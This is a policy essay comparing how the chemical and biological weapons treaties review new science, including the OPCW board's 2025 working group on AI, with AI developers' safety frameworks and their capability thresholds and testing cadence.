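# How Arms Control Science Reviews Anticipate Dangerous Capabilities, and What Their Record Implies for AI Safety Frameworks

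## The weapons treaties, their science advisers and AI safety frameworks

Arms control science reviews are regular checks on whether new research has opened a route to weapons that a treaty's drafters did not foresee. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, both provide for them. Each treaty bans an entire category of weapon and has to keep working as the underlying science changes. AI companies have taken on a similar task. Since 2023, several have published policies for testing their models for dangerous abilities, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and for strengthening their protections when a model comes close to such an ability.

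The weapons treaties and AI safety frameworks must both cover capabilities that do not exist yet, and someone has to notice when those capabilities arrive. Careful drafting can do much to cover unknown capabilities, but noticing their arrival requires standing arrangements: people with the right expertise, access to evidence, a timetable, and a way to reach whoever can act. The chemical treaty has these arrangements, the biological treaty has only some of them, and AI developers have built their own in about three years.

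### The Chemical Weapons Convention and its science board

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII* establishes the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty from The Hague. Its main decision-making body is the Conference of the States Parties, which normally meets once a year and gives every member state one vote. An Executive Council of 41 members supervises the work between sessions. A Technical Secretariat, headed by a Director-General, employs the inspectors and carries out inspections.

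Two paragraphs of Article VIII deal with science. Paragraph 21(h) requires the Conference to review scientific and technological developments that could affect how the treaty operates, and to have the Director-General set up a Scientific Advisory Board (SAB). Paragraph 22 provides for review conferences, held about every five years, where members examine how the treaty is working. It requires these reviews to "take into account any relevant scientific and technological developments", though states may disagree with the scientists. The board has written a report for each of the five review conferences so far. The reports date from 2003, 2008, 2012, 2018 and 2023, according to the latest, the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2023).

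The board has 25 members. The Director-General chooses them from member states' nominees, taking into account the spread of scientific fields and regions, under the terms of reference in the OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board* (2004). They come from universities, research institutes, chemical companies and defence organisations. They serve for three years, can be given a second term, and sit as individuals, not as delegates of their governments. The board first met in 1998, according to the OPCW's *Science Advice, Science Diplomacy and Science Communication*. When a subject needs more depth than the full board can give it, the Director-General can set up a temporary working group. A board member chairs the group, which includes outside experts and has a limited time to answer one specific question.

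Spotting new dangers is only part of the board's job. Its terms of reference list seven functions, including answering technical questions from the Secretariat, assessing inspectors' methods, and reporting on new equipment that might help inspectors. A development in chemistry can interest the board because it makes a weapon easier to build or to detect.

The board also has no power to decide anything. It reports to the Director-General, who writes a response and passes both documents on to the member states. If a state proposes a change to the treaty's lists of chemicals, the board can advise on the proposal, but its terms of reference don't allow it to propose changes itself. The Conference makes decisions of substance and is supposed to reach them by consensus. If consensus fails, the chair defers the vote for 24 hours and tries again to reach one, and only then can a two-thirds majority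 decide. Keeping the board advisory probably protects its scientists from the heavy pressure governments would put on them if they could impose new obligations. But it also causes delay, because a warning from the board has to pass through the Director-General and then the member states before anything changes.

### A rule about purpose and three lists

Chemists can make new poisons that a treaty banning poisons by name would not cover, so the Chemical Weapons Convention bans them by purpose. Article II defines a toxic chemical as any chemical, whatever its origin, that can kill, temporarily disable or permanently injure people or animals through its chemical effect on living processes. Every such chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such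 as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not rely on toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control. Lawyers and diplomats call this rule the general-purpose criterion, and the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that it applies to a chemical whether or not it appears on any list.

Chlorine is the plainest example. Industry produces more than 55 million tonnes of it a year, and it appears on none of the treaty's lists, but it becomes a chemical weapon if someone releases it to hurt people. *What is a chemical weapon?*, an article on the disarmament blog The Trench, set out this reasoning in April 2018, while the OPCW was investigating an attack on the Syrian town of Douma. The article also reports that none of the diplomats who negotiated the treaty in the late 1980s and early 1990s believed chlorine would again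 be a weapon of choice, as it had been in the First World War. They were wrong, but the treaty still covered chlorine because it defines chemical weapons by purpose. Such a rule protects people when drafters predict badly, as well as when they cannot know what future chemistry will produce.

An annex to the treaty lists chemicals in three Schedules. The negotiators chose the chemicals based on their toxicity, history of use in war and commercial utility, according to *Fundamental Provisions*, by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Schedule 1 holds chemicals with almost no use except as weapons, and members may make them only in small volumes under strict supervision. Schedules 2 and 3 hold chemicals with progressively more civilian use and have lighter controls. Members must declare their activities with scheduled chemicals, and OPCW inspectors can check the declarations.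 The annex states that the Schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

The treaty needs the Schedules as well as the criterion because inspectors cannot see intent. They can measure what is in a storage tank and compare the amount with what the government declared, but this works only if governments know in advance what to declare, and the criterion does not tell them. If the treaty had only the Schedules, however, every unlisted chemical would be lawful, and a government that wanted a weapon would only have to find one that the negotiators had left out. Longer lists would not have solved this because, as The Trench points out, the sheer volume of chlorine in trade would defeat any inspection scheme. As a partial remedy, firms that produce more than a set quantity of certain unlisted organic chemicals must also report their production.

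Combining the two rules has a political weakness, because governments can argue over which deserves more weight. According to The Trench, Russia tends to stress the Schedules over the criterion, and this has shaped its position on chlorine.

For the science advisers, this means that the measures for enforcing the ban can become outdated even though the ban itself does not. A new nerve agent is illegal from the day it is invented if its makers intend it as a weapon. But no government has to declare it as a scheduled chemical, inspectors have no routine reason to look for it, and laboratories may lack the reference data to recognise it. In its 2023 report, the board identified a gap of this sort in its discussion of AI and advised close monitoring of how easily and quickly chemists could use AI tools to design new toxic chemicals outside the Schedules.

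### The Biological Weapons Convention

The older treaty has a much lighter structure. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, describes a treaty of only 15 articles that has 189 member states. The convention was the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited only the use of biological weapons, and the convention added bans on developing, producing and stockpiling them.

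Its central rule resembles the general-purpose criterion. Article I bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for peaceful purposes, and it covers agents that scientists create or alter as well as those found in nature. Members have since confirmed how far this reaches. The BWC Seventh Review Conference reaffirmed that Article I extends to every advance in the life sciences, and to advances in any other field of science that bears on the convention. The convention has no Schedules, however, and so it has no agreed inventory against which an inspector could check anything. It has no inspectors either. (Toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce, fall under both treaties, and the chemical treaty's Schedule 1 lists two of them.)

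Like its chemical counterpart, the biological treaty obliges its members to consider science. Article XII, reproduced in UNODA's *Science and Technology under the Biological Weapons Convention*, calls for a conference to review how the treaty operates, taking account of new scientific and technological developments. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, complained to the treaty's members in December 2026 that it has no standing body to assess science and no way to verify compliance, as The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reported. The members had decided at their Ninth Review Conference to develop a science review mechanism, a decision quoted in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). They were still negotiating its details in August 2026, with the next review conference due in 2027, according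 to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

The two treaties therefore make a useful if imperfect comparison. Both have a broad rule and a review about every five years, but only the chemical treaty has a standing science board. Any difference in how well they have anticipated new dangers might come from the board, but it might also come from the chemical treaty's inspectorate or larger organisation, or from differences between chemistry and biology.

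### AI safety frameworks

An AI safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties dangerous capabilities in its models to required safeguards. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company adopted a framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that twelve existed by December 2025 and compared them. Most set out which capabilities would be dangerous, how the company will test for them, how it will prevent theft and misuse of the model, and when it will stop deployment or development. The frameworks were voluntary at first, but California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one.

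A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which an AI safety framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Developers usually derive it from a scenario, asking how a model could contribute to a catastrophe and what abilities it would need to do so. In biology, a common threshold is the point at which a model could give someone with basic scientific training significant help in making a known weapon.

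An alert threshold is set below the capability threshold, so that a developer has time to act before the model reaches the higher level. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses the term for a signal that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The alert threshold therefore depends on the evaluation cadence, meaning how often, or after how much progress, the developer tests a model against the thresholds. In METR's comparison, some developers set the cadence in calendar months, some set it by growth in computing power or performance, and many test before releasing a new model. Google DeepMind (2024) aimed to test often enough to have notice before a model reaches the capability threshold. If tests are rare, the gap between the two thresholds has to be wide. If models start to improve faster, the same gap gives less time, and the developer has to test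 more often or lower the alert threshold.

A capability threshold resembles the chemical treaty's Schedules more than its general-purpose criterion, because it names a danger in advance and attaches duties to it. METR found that policies most often covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, while only some covered large-scale manipulation or models that copy themselves across servers. An ability that nobody has named may trigger no safeguard. Some developers commit to looking for further categories of risk to add to their lists, whereas the chemical treaty already bans unlisted weapons.

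Member states also answer to one another, whereas a developer typically writes its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and judges the results. It can also rewrite its policy quickly. Anthropic released three new versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) between the end of April and early July 2026, when the members of a treaty on a five-year cycle would barely have had time to agree an agenda. The developer has much better access to evidence, though, because it has the model and can test it before anyone outside the company uses it. The chemical board has to work largely from what scientists publish and governments choose to share, which leaves out secret weapons programmes.

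### From a sign of danger to a protective measure

In both fields, a warning must pass through several steps before it protects anyone, and it can fail at any of them. The first step is to scan journals, patents, industry and test results for early signs. The people scanning must then decide what they will accept as evidence. A published experiment is easier to accept than a defector's account of a secret laboratory or a single alarming test of an unfinished model.

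Reviewers then judge whether the evidence points to a real danger, and how soon it might arrive. They can miss a danger by failing to warn of it before it arrives, or raise a false alarm about one that does not arrive. Reviewers who demand stronger evidence will raise fewer false alarms but, other things being equal, will miss more dangers.

After that, someone with authority has to decide, whether that is the member states of the chemical treaty or the leadership of a company. The response lag is the time from the warning until a protective measure takes effect, including the work that follows a decision, such as equipping laboratories or securing a model against theft. This lag already matters in practice for AI developers. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model might meet the company's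 "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capability.

A developer still has to set the capability threshold, its alert threshold, and how often to run evaluations. These choices depend on how well the earlier steps work. If evidence tends to arrive late or decisions take long, the developer needs a lower alert threshold, more frequent tests, or both. The size of these adjustments depends on how long the delays are and how often warnings turn out to be right. The chemical and biological weapons treaties have decades of experience with both.

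## How the chemical weapons board scans science

The OPCW relies mainly on the 25 members of its Scientific Advisory Board to notice new routes to chemical weapons. The members hold posts elsewhere and meet for a few days at a time. They hear from specialists, read published research, discuss it in closed session and write down what they agree on. How well this works depends a good deal on who takes part and who sets the questions.

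### Members, questions and sessions

Only citizens of member states can join the board. Under the OPCW's *Terms of Reference of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2011), the Director-General should prefer nominees who follow the relevant science and know how the treaty works in practice. Members sign secrecy agreements and must disclose any activity that could affect their impartiality. The preference for treaty experience makes sense for a body that also advises inspectors, but it probably favours chemists over people from other fields. This can cause difficulty. The board's working group on AI reported in the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that many of the breakthroughs that might affect the treaty come from outside chemistry, where the OPCW has less expertise.

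The Director-General can put any item within the board's remit on its agenda, the Secretariat can ask it for technical advice, and the Conference can direct it to advise a review conference. The Director-General can also call an extra meeting, sometimes because the Executive Council or the Conference wants one. A government that wants the board's opinion has to go through the Secretariat, which handles all formal communication between board members and states. The board can also take up a subject unprompted, because its standing duties include reporting on relevant science.

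The OPCW's list of board documents includes five replies to requests from the Director-General, dated 2014 to 2017. All five concern how the treaty is run, such as which riot control agents governments have to declare and how to store samples. The board does most of its looking ahead in its own sessions, workshops and working groups.

The board must meet at least once a year in The Hague. It produced three session reports a year in 2021 and 2022, the two years before a review conference, and one a year from 2023 to 2025. Under the decision that set up the board, the OPCW budget pays for travel to one meeting a year, and any further meetings must cost the organisation nothing. The Secretariat therefore asks governments for voluntary contributions to a trust fund, so how often the board examines new science depends partly on donors.

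Briefings take up much of a session. In May 2024, seven outside speakers covered subjects including persistent nerve agents, machine learning, drones and laboratory automation, and OPCW staff reported on their own work (OPCW, 2024). Members adopt their report by consensus, but if they cannot agree on a conclusion or recommendation, the rules provide for the report to include the minority view. This provision is valuable because the board is meant to spot new dangers, and the first member to notice one may well be alone.

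### Working groups, workshops and the official reply

A temporary working group sends its report to the board, whose members can comment on it but must attach it unaltered to their annual report. Since 2014, these groups have reported on the convergence of chemistry and biology, education, verification, investigative science, biological toxins and AI.

The board uses workshops to hear from people whom governments did not nominate. It held four in 2016 and 2017, on chemical forensics, the treatment of people exposed to chemical weapons, emerging technologies, and trends in chemical production. Its partners for the emerging technologies workshop included the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry and the national science academies of Brazil and the United States. Much of the remaining evidence comes from published research. The AI group's report has more than a hundred footnotes,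 many citing journal articles.

Governments have had very different amounts of time to study the board's five-yearly reports. In 2018, they had almost seven months between the report's date and the chair's address to the review conference. In 2023, they had less than twelve weeks before the conference opened, which left delegates little time to consult their own scientists.

The Director-General has taken different amounts of time to reply in writing to the board's reports. The OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Thirty-Eighth Session* (2024) came about five weeks after the board's report, and the OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025) came nearly ten weeks after. The OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2023), which covers the five-yearly report, has the same date as that report, so governments could read the scientists' findings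 and the Director-General's opinion of them together.

The Director-General is involved in nearly every stage of this process. The Trench points out that the treaty makes the Director-General responsible, in consultation with the member states, for organising and running the board. A Director-General interested in a subject can advance it quickly, but the rules do not require a less interested one to set up a working group.

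### How AI reached the board's agenda

The AI group traced the board's interest in AI back to 2012. In that year's report to the Third Review Conference, the board noted that scientists were sharing more data and building larger databases of chemicals, especially biologically active ones. It probably takes some hindsight to count this remark about data as the start of AI monitoring, but the trend was important because the growth of data later helped drive advances in AI.

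AI came up at the 2017 workshop on emerging technologies in Brazil. The board's 2018 report had a section on big data, informatics and AI, and recommended that the board and the Secretariat keep assessing them. In June 2022 the board spent two days on AI in drug discovery, laboratory automation and the planning of chemical syntheses. In 2023 it advised monitoring AI closely, for its opportunities as well as its risks.

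The field advanced during the four years between the 2018 recommendation and the 2022 workshop. According to the OPCW's *Summary of the First Meeting* (2025), Teodoro Laino of IBM told the AI group that an IBM system for planning syntheses and programming laboratory robots had been in use since 2019. In March 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues published a widely cited warning. The commercial drug-discovery model they had adapted generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including some related to known chemical weapons. The board had singled out the field before either development, but Urbina and colleagues were the ones who showed concretely how someone might misuse it.

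The OPCW's work on AI sped up in 2024. In April, the Director-General brought ten AI experts to the OPCW for two days. In May, the board recommended a temporary working group (OPCW, 2025), and the Director-General announced it in July. In October, the OPCW and Morocco held a conference in Rabat on AI and the treaty, with 190 participants from 46 member states. The working group's mandate began on 1 January 2025, about seven months after the board recommended it.

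### The 2025 working group on AI

Catharina Müller-Buschbaum, a board member who works at the consulting firm Accenture, chaired the group, which had 15 members from 14 states. Only three sat on the board, and the other 12 were outside experts (Hotchkiss and Mousannif, 2026, *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*). This allowed the OPCW to draw on AI specialists without waiting for board seats to open.

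The mandate covered six technical areas, which the members divided among four subgroups:

- Subgroup 1 studied AI that plans how to make chemicals, along with automated and remote laboratories.
- Subgroup 2 studied the management, protection and reliability of data.
- Subgroup 3 studied the prediction of chemical properties and the combining of readings from different sensors.
- Subgroup 4 studied simulation and training.

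In each area, members had to say what people could newly do, which obstacles remained, and what outside factors might speed up or slow down adoption. The first question is close to asking about uplift, AI developers' term for how much a tool improves someone's ability to do harm compared with the tools they already had.

The full group met three times, in April, June and September 2025, and held online meetings every two weeks for most of the year. Earlier groups on investigative science and biological toxins had each taken nearly two years from their first meeting to their final report, but the AI group took about eleven months. The European Union and the United States paid for its activities, and China hosted the June meeting, which was held in Shanghai according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Second Meeting* (2025). Outsiders could follow the discussions only after a delay. The OPCW's *Summary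 of the Third Meeting* (2025), for example, came out in December, two and a half months after the meeting.

Much of the evidence came from 26 presentations, 13 by invited experts, ten by group members and three by OPCW staff. Some members worked for companies with a stake in the subject. Michael Kuiper of Google DeepMind led the subgroup on synthesis planning and automated laboratories, which also wrote much of the material on misuse. Developers know their own systems better than outsiders, but they may have commercial reasons to prefer light controls. The disclosure rule applies to such interests, and the Director-General can ask a member with a conflict to give up the activity that causes it or leave the group.

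The group also used an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, to combine members' contributions into draft text for its report. The experts then reviewed the draft. In an annex on methods, the members judged the results better than people or AI could have produced alone, but they gave no comparison to support this. Each subgroup took its findings to the full group, which agreed on them by consensus.

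### What the group found

Making a chemical weapon has in the past required a plan, practical experience, specialised equipment and access to the right materials. The AI group found that synthesis-planning tools can now do part of the intellectual work, which reduces the time and expertise needed. Many suppliers offer these tools, some with little or no check on who uses them, and people can run open-source versions on their own computers. Users would still have to obtain the materials and carry out the work, so the group claimed only that AI lowers some of the barriers.

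Automated laboratories could lower other barriers. A cloud laboratory uses robots to run experiments for customers, who may be in another country. A study by the research organisation RAND identified 15 organisations that run such laboratories. In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses the next experiment based on the last result. These systems remain most common in advanced research, but the group expected them to spread as equipment becomes more modular and easier to buy. A customer could then, in principle, design a chemical and have it made without handling anything. Authorities that look for weapons programmes by watching who buys chemicals and equipment would see only part of the activity. The group's chapter on automation cites no case of anyone making a weapon this way.

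Carolyn Browne, the OPCW's Director of Verification, raised a related problem at the group's first meeting. New methods might let someone make a chemical weapon in quantities too small for governments to have to declare, which casts doubt on an inspection system built around the Schedules. The Secretariat had begun to explore basing more of its work on risk, but member states do not agree on how to define risk for inspections. Almost a third of them also lack national laws to enforce their obligations, so the declarations that inspectors rely on are already incomplete.

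Because more of the relevant work now happens on computers, the group looked for signs of misuse in digital records. It suggested watching for unusual patterns of queries, users who hide their identity when asking about sensitive subjects, and work on toxic chemicals with no apparent legitimate purpose. It wanted the OPCW to develop a fuller list for national authorities, perhaps through workshops with government experts.

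These signs are plausible, but the group took them largely from general literature on AI risks and draft guidance from the US government. It did not test them on past cases or estimate how often they would appear in innocent research, so nobody yet knows how many false alarms they would produce. The signs would also be hard to check for, because the companies that run online platforms hold the records and the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. When people run a tool on their own computers, there may be no record for anyone else to examine.

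The group made 16 recommendations, several of them meant to give the OPCW earlier notice of danger. It advised the OPCW to follow developments in automated laboratories, keep a list of companies that sell synthesis-planning tools, and build links with AI developers and scientific journals. It also recommended exploring the use of AI to find unlisted chemicals that might become weapons, so that laboratories can prepare to detect them. Half of the recommendations, including this last one, concern the OPCW's own use of AI, for example to process declarations or train inspectors. This breadth fits the board's remit, but it makes warnings harder for diplomats to find among advice about chatbots and virtual-reality training.

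Hotchkiss and Mousannif described the analysis as "policy-neutral" and said that political considerations were for the Director-General and the member states. The group kept to that division. None of its recommendations sets a level of capability at which governments should act, which would be the equivalent of a capability threshold in an AI safety framework.

### Staying close to the present

The group chose not to consider "speculative or long-term technological possibilities". This was in keeping with its mandate, since the Director-General had asked about the current state of the art and expected near-term progress. By contrast, an earlier Director-General had encouraged the board to be "forward thinking, innovative, and bold" in its report to the Fourth Review Conference, according to a January 2018 OPCW document.

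A group that works by consensus and writes for governments with competing interests has good reasons for caution. A doubtful prediction about the distant future could give a sceptical government an excuse to dismiss the rest of the report. Findings about existing tools are easier to check, and OPCW staff can act on them straight away.

But a warning about the near term may come too late, because some protective measures, such as getting inspectors new equipment and laboratories new reference data, can take years. Ruling out speculation can also exclude near-term dangers that are poorly documented, sometimes because of secrecy, as with the Novichok nerve agents. Some unlikely developments would be harmful enough to justify preparation. The group could have discussed these in a separate section labeled as conjecture, although 15 experts might have struggled to agree on what to include.

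Relying on published research further limits how far ahead the group can see. Its account of synthesis-planning tools cites three papers, all from 2022 or 2023, so they were roughly three to four years old when the OPCW published the report in March 2026. The presentations and fortnightly meetings presumably helped to fill the gap. The chapter also describes AI agents, systems that can pursue a broad goal through many steps with little supervision, as already able to coordinate several stages of chemical design. That passage is more up to date, but it cites no source, so outsiders will find it harder to assess. The chapter also gives no dates or probabilities, so it will be difficult to say later whether the group was right.

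### Committing to look again

The group also concluded that, because AI is changing so fast, no single time-limited assessment could remain sufficient. Repeated reviews partly make up for the group's short view ahead, because experts who look often do not need to see as far. But the reviews must be frequent enough to leave time for a response. If experts could see a danger one year ahead and protection took nine months to put in place, they would need to look at least every three months. A review every five years would usually miss the chance to act.

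The OPCW report does not set a timetable of this kind. It suggests periodic staff assessments, expert meetings, small groups drawn from the board, or some combination, but it does not specify how often these should happen, what finding should prompt a full review, or who would pay. The recommendation resembles the board's advice in 2018 and 2023. A committee can easily agree to further monitoring because it does not oblige anyone to decide that a danger has become serious. Continuous monitoring can even make that decision harder if each change looks too small to justify it.

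The advice on automated laboratories is more specific. The group wanted the OPCW to talk regularly with leading developers, carry out technical assessments and run exercises based on real uses. Exercises could give the OPCW its own evidence before anything appeared in a journal. They would also require more expertise than the Secretariat has, and the group also recommended hiring data scientists and software engineers.

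The OPCW has continued to address AI since the report came out. In June 2026, its annual workshop in Seoul on the peaceful use of chemistry focused on AI for the first time, according to Indian Chemical News' *AI reshapes future of chemistry as global experts gather in Seoul* (2026). If the five-year pattern holds, the board's next full report to a review conference will be due around 2028.

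## How the biological weapons treaty reviews science without a standing board

The Biological Weapons Convention has never had a body like the chemical treaty's Scientific Advisory Board. Since their first review conference in 1980, its members have relied on papers from national governments, expert panels that meet for a single task, and expert meetings between conferences. In 2022 they agreed to develop something more permanent. The last scheduled session of talks on it opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026.

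### Papers, panels and meetings of experts

Before each review conference, governments can submit papers on research they think affects the treaty, and delegates draw on these papers as they negotiate a final declaration. Each government chooses the subjects and authors of its papers and what to leave out. No group of scientists has the job of weighing one paper against another.

In *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention*, Forman, Stevance and Popovici (2025) counted only twelve governments that submitted papers on science or science advice between the 2016 and 2022 conferences, plus the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mainly developing countries. The treaty has 189 members today. Forman and colleagues attribute the low number partly to a lack of resources. They also cite a 2021 index in which 183 of 195 countries had no national oversight of biological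 research that could be misused. The papers therefore probably reflect the worries of a small group of well-equipped countries.

Members have also set up panels to answer particular questions. In 1992 and 1993, for instance, a panel of government experts studied measures that might let members check one another's compliance. It disbanded after finishing its report, so it had no responsibility for following the science afterwards.

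Meetings of experts come closest to regular monitoring. One such meeting discussed science and technology on 31 July and 2 August 2019, according to the BWC Meeting of Experts' *Report of the 2019 Meeting of Experts* (2019). The last item on its agenda was to adopt a "factual report" of the discussion. Diplomats seem to use this phrase for a short summary that includes conflicting views, and to call a report with conclusions and recommendations "substantive", as Richard Guthrie, an analyst who attends the treaty's meetings, explained in CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026). A government can learn from a factual report what other governments think, but it has to work out for itself whether there is reason to worry.

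These meetings take place only if members agree to hold them, so a dispute about an unrelated matter can leave members with no meeting at which to discuss science. The 2016 review conference could not agree on a programme of work and passed the task to an annual meeting in 2017, which approved a programme for 2018 to 2020, according to CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026).

### Genetic engineering and the Soviet programme

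For the 1980 conference, experts from Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union wrote a joint paper on new science. These three governments are the treaty's depositaries, which keep its official documents. Biologists had been able to move genes from one organism to another for less than a decade, and the experts had to judge whether this would matter for weapons. They accepted that the new techniques could make it easier to alter microorganisms for use in war. But they thought the altered organisms were unlikely to improve on natural agents enough to give anyone compelling new motives to break the treaty in the foreseeable future.

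The Soviet government was already breaking the treaty. In the early 1970s, at about the time it signed, it had begun a large, secret expansion of its biological weapons programme, partly to use the new genetics. Much of the research took place under Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian developer of medicines and vaccines. Western governments learned how big the programme was after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, left for the United States in 1992, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme the same year.

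One of the three governments behind the 1980 paper therefore had the motive the experts had played down. The Soviet experts may not have known this, because the programme kept its work secret from most Soviet officials and scientists too.

The experts were right about the technology, since genetic engineering did interest weapons-makers, but they were wrong about motive. Correcting that mistake required intelligence about what one government was doing in secret, which scientific journals could not provide. There had been at least one sign. In April 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk died of anthrax near a military laboratory, and the US government raised the outbreak publicly during the 1980 conference. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the treaty provided no inspectors to investigate. Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had been responsible.

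This was mostly a failure of intelligence and enforcement, but the experts contributed to it. They could have reported only that the new techniques would help someone who wanted a weapon. Instead, they added that few would want the results, which made a reason for vigilance seem reassuring. A standing board would have known no more about Biopreparat than they did, but its members might have been more willing to leave out motive if they had not been writing on behalf of governments.

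Members were more cautious at their next conference, in 1986. In their final declaration, they noted concerns about genetic engineering and biotechnology and confirmed that the ban covered both. They also agreed to exchange information about high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, but nobody could check what governments submitted. The members had therefore corrected their view of the science within six years, well before Pasechnik defected, but the Soviet programme continued.

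### The first virus made from its published sequence

The laboratory synthesis of viruses is a better test of scientific foresight, because the scientists worked in the open. In July 2002, Jeronimo Cello, Aniko Paul and Eckard Wimmer of the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported that they had made infectious poliovirus using its published genetic sequence, without a natural sample. Until then, governments had tried to keep dangerous viruses from people who might misuse them largely by controlling who held samples, and the experiment suggested that this would not always be enough.

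The treaty's members had not collectively warned of it. At their 1996 conference, they declared that the ban covered applications resulting from genome studies. The declaration made clear that a weapon based on such work would be illegal, but it did not predict what researchers would be able to do or when. Governments' own papers discussed genomics in more detail than the declaration did.

The next conference opened in November 2001, before the polio experiment became public. Members disagreed over verification and suspended the meeting for a year without agreeing on a declaration. When they returned in November 2002, four months after the experiment became public, they agreed only to hold annual meetings on subjects such as national laws, disease surveillance and codes of conduct for scientists. They did not complete another full review until 2006, ten years after the previous one and four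 years after the experiment.

Poor foresight was part of the problem, but the review timetable was the larger part. The experiment was published openly, so even a committee that had failed to predict it could have assessed it within months. A standing board would have helped far more in this case than with Biopreparat. The members missed the arrival of a capability rather than an attack, since nobody is known to have used a virus made this way as a weapon.

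The treaty's members may now face a similar case. At the opening of the August 2026 talks, the chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, drew attention to reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The members still had no scientific body they could ask to assess those reports.

### The proposed advisory mechanism

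The 2022 review conference created a working group, open to all members, to plan a science mechanism and other ways to strengthen the treaty. According to the BWC Working Group's draft report, the conference gave the group 15 working days a year from 2023 to 2026 and urged it to finish before the end of 2025. The group missed that target. Forman and colleagues found that members broadly agree they need a science mechanism. Most of the argument has been about who would control it.

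Two bodies would share the work. Scientists from any member state could join the larger one, the Review Group, which would discuss developments and supply material. A Reporting Committee of up to 25 members, drawn from the Review Group, would turn this material into reports and recommendations. The mechanism could also set up temporary working groups to bring in outside specialists. The United Nations' disarmament research institute described the design as a hybrid that tries to combine broad participation with focused technical work (UNIDIR, 2026).

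In the draft that delegates discussed in August 2026, the Review Group would meet for four days a year in Geneva. The Reporting Committee would meet twice, for three days each time, and could also meet informally online. Members would pay for the mechanism through their regular contributions, with voluntary donations on top. Its meetings might therefore depend less on donors than the chemical board's do.

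The committee borrows much from the chemical board, including its size. CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025) reports that in August 2025 Meyer presented a diagram of the mechanism's reporting powers based on the board's. The Review Group has no counterpart in the chemical treaty. It would let countries with few specialists take part, and governments might find it harder to dismiss findings that their own scientists had helped to produce. But the committee's reports would have to pass through the group before reaching governments, which adds a step where someone could delay or soften a warning.

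Choosing the first committee also raises a circular problem. Under a proposal that gained support in February 2026, governments would nominate candidates, the mechanism's chair would consult them and draw up a list, and the review conference would adopt the list as a package. CBW Events pointed out that the chair would have to be in place before the conference that creates the mechanism. The treaty's members would probably need a one-off arrangement for the first committee.

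Another difficulty is who chooses the scientists' topics. The chemical board can take up a subject unprompted. In the version of the biological plan that delegates debated on 18 August 2026, the Review Group would discuss topics that the review conference assigned and any others that member states approved. The mechanism would report on scientific developments at the members' request. Three days later, negotiators agreed on revised wording about topics. If the final version still requires governments to approve each new subject, and to do so by consensus, any one of them could keep an awkward subject off the agenda. Forman and colleagues recommended letting the experts offer advice on their own initiative, which would reduce this risk.

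Delegates disagreed in a similar way over the mechanism's broad themes. Guthrie (2026) reports that the February draft had the review conference choose them by consensus, and that a number of delegates wanted to delete "by consensus" because the working group would otherwise be telling the conference how to run itself. Others wanted to keep the phrase. CBW Events (2025) reports that some delegates had also argued in August 2025 for "technology-agnostic" wording that would not go out of date as research moved on. That approach has served the treaty's ban well, since the ban names no particular technologies. It is less useful for planning a year's scientific work, because someone eventually has to decide which technologies to examine.

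The rules on temporary working groups matter for the same reason. Some members wanted only the review conference to be able to create them, while others warned that waiting up to five years would leave the mechanism unable to respond to events. A draft that delegates discussed in February would let the mechanism's chair propose a group, which would go ahead unless a member objected. This would be quick, but it would give every member a veto, and CBW Events noted that it left open who would decide on funding. In August, negotiators agreed that such groups "may be established for a specific time".

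### Independence and conflicts of interest

Delegates have long agreed that the scientists should act as individuals and not speak for their governments, but they have found it harder to decide what that requires. On 18 August 2026, they spent much of a meeting on a draft paragraph that asked each expert to declare any activity that might affect their actual or apparent impartiality. The machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group* contains the arguments.

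Meyer doubted that the paragraph would achieve much. He asked whether members would blame an expert who hid shares in a biotechnology company or the government that had nominated the expert. There was no penalty for either. Canada's delegate, who has a scientific background, replied that researchers routinely declare such interests and that the purpose is openness, not punishment. The US delegate added that a conflict of interest need not disqualify anyone, because the people with the most relevant experience often have one.

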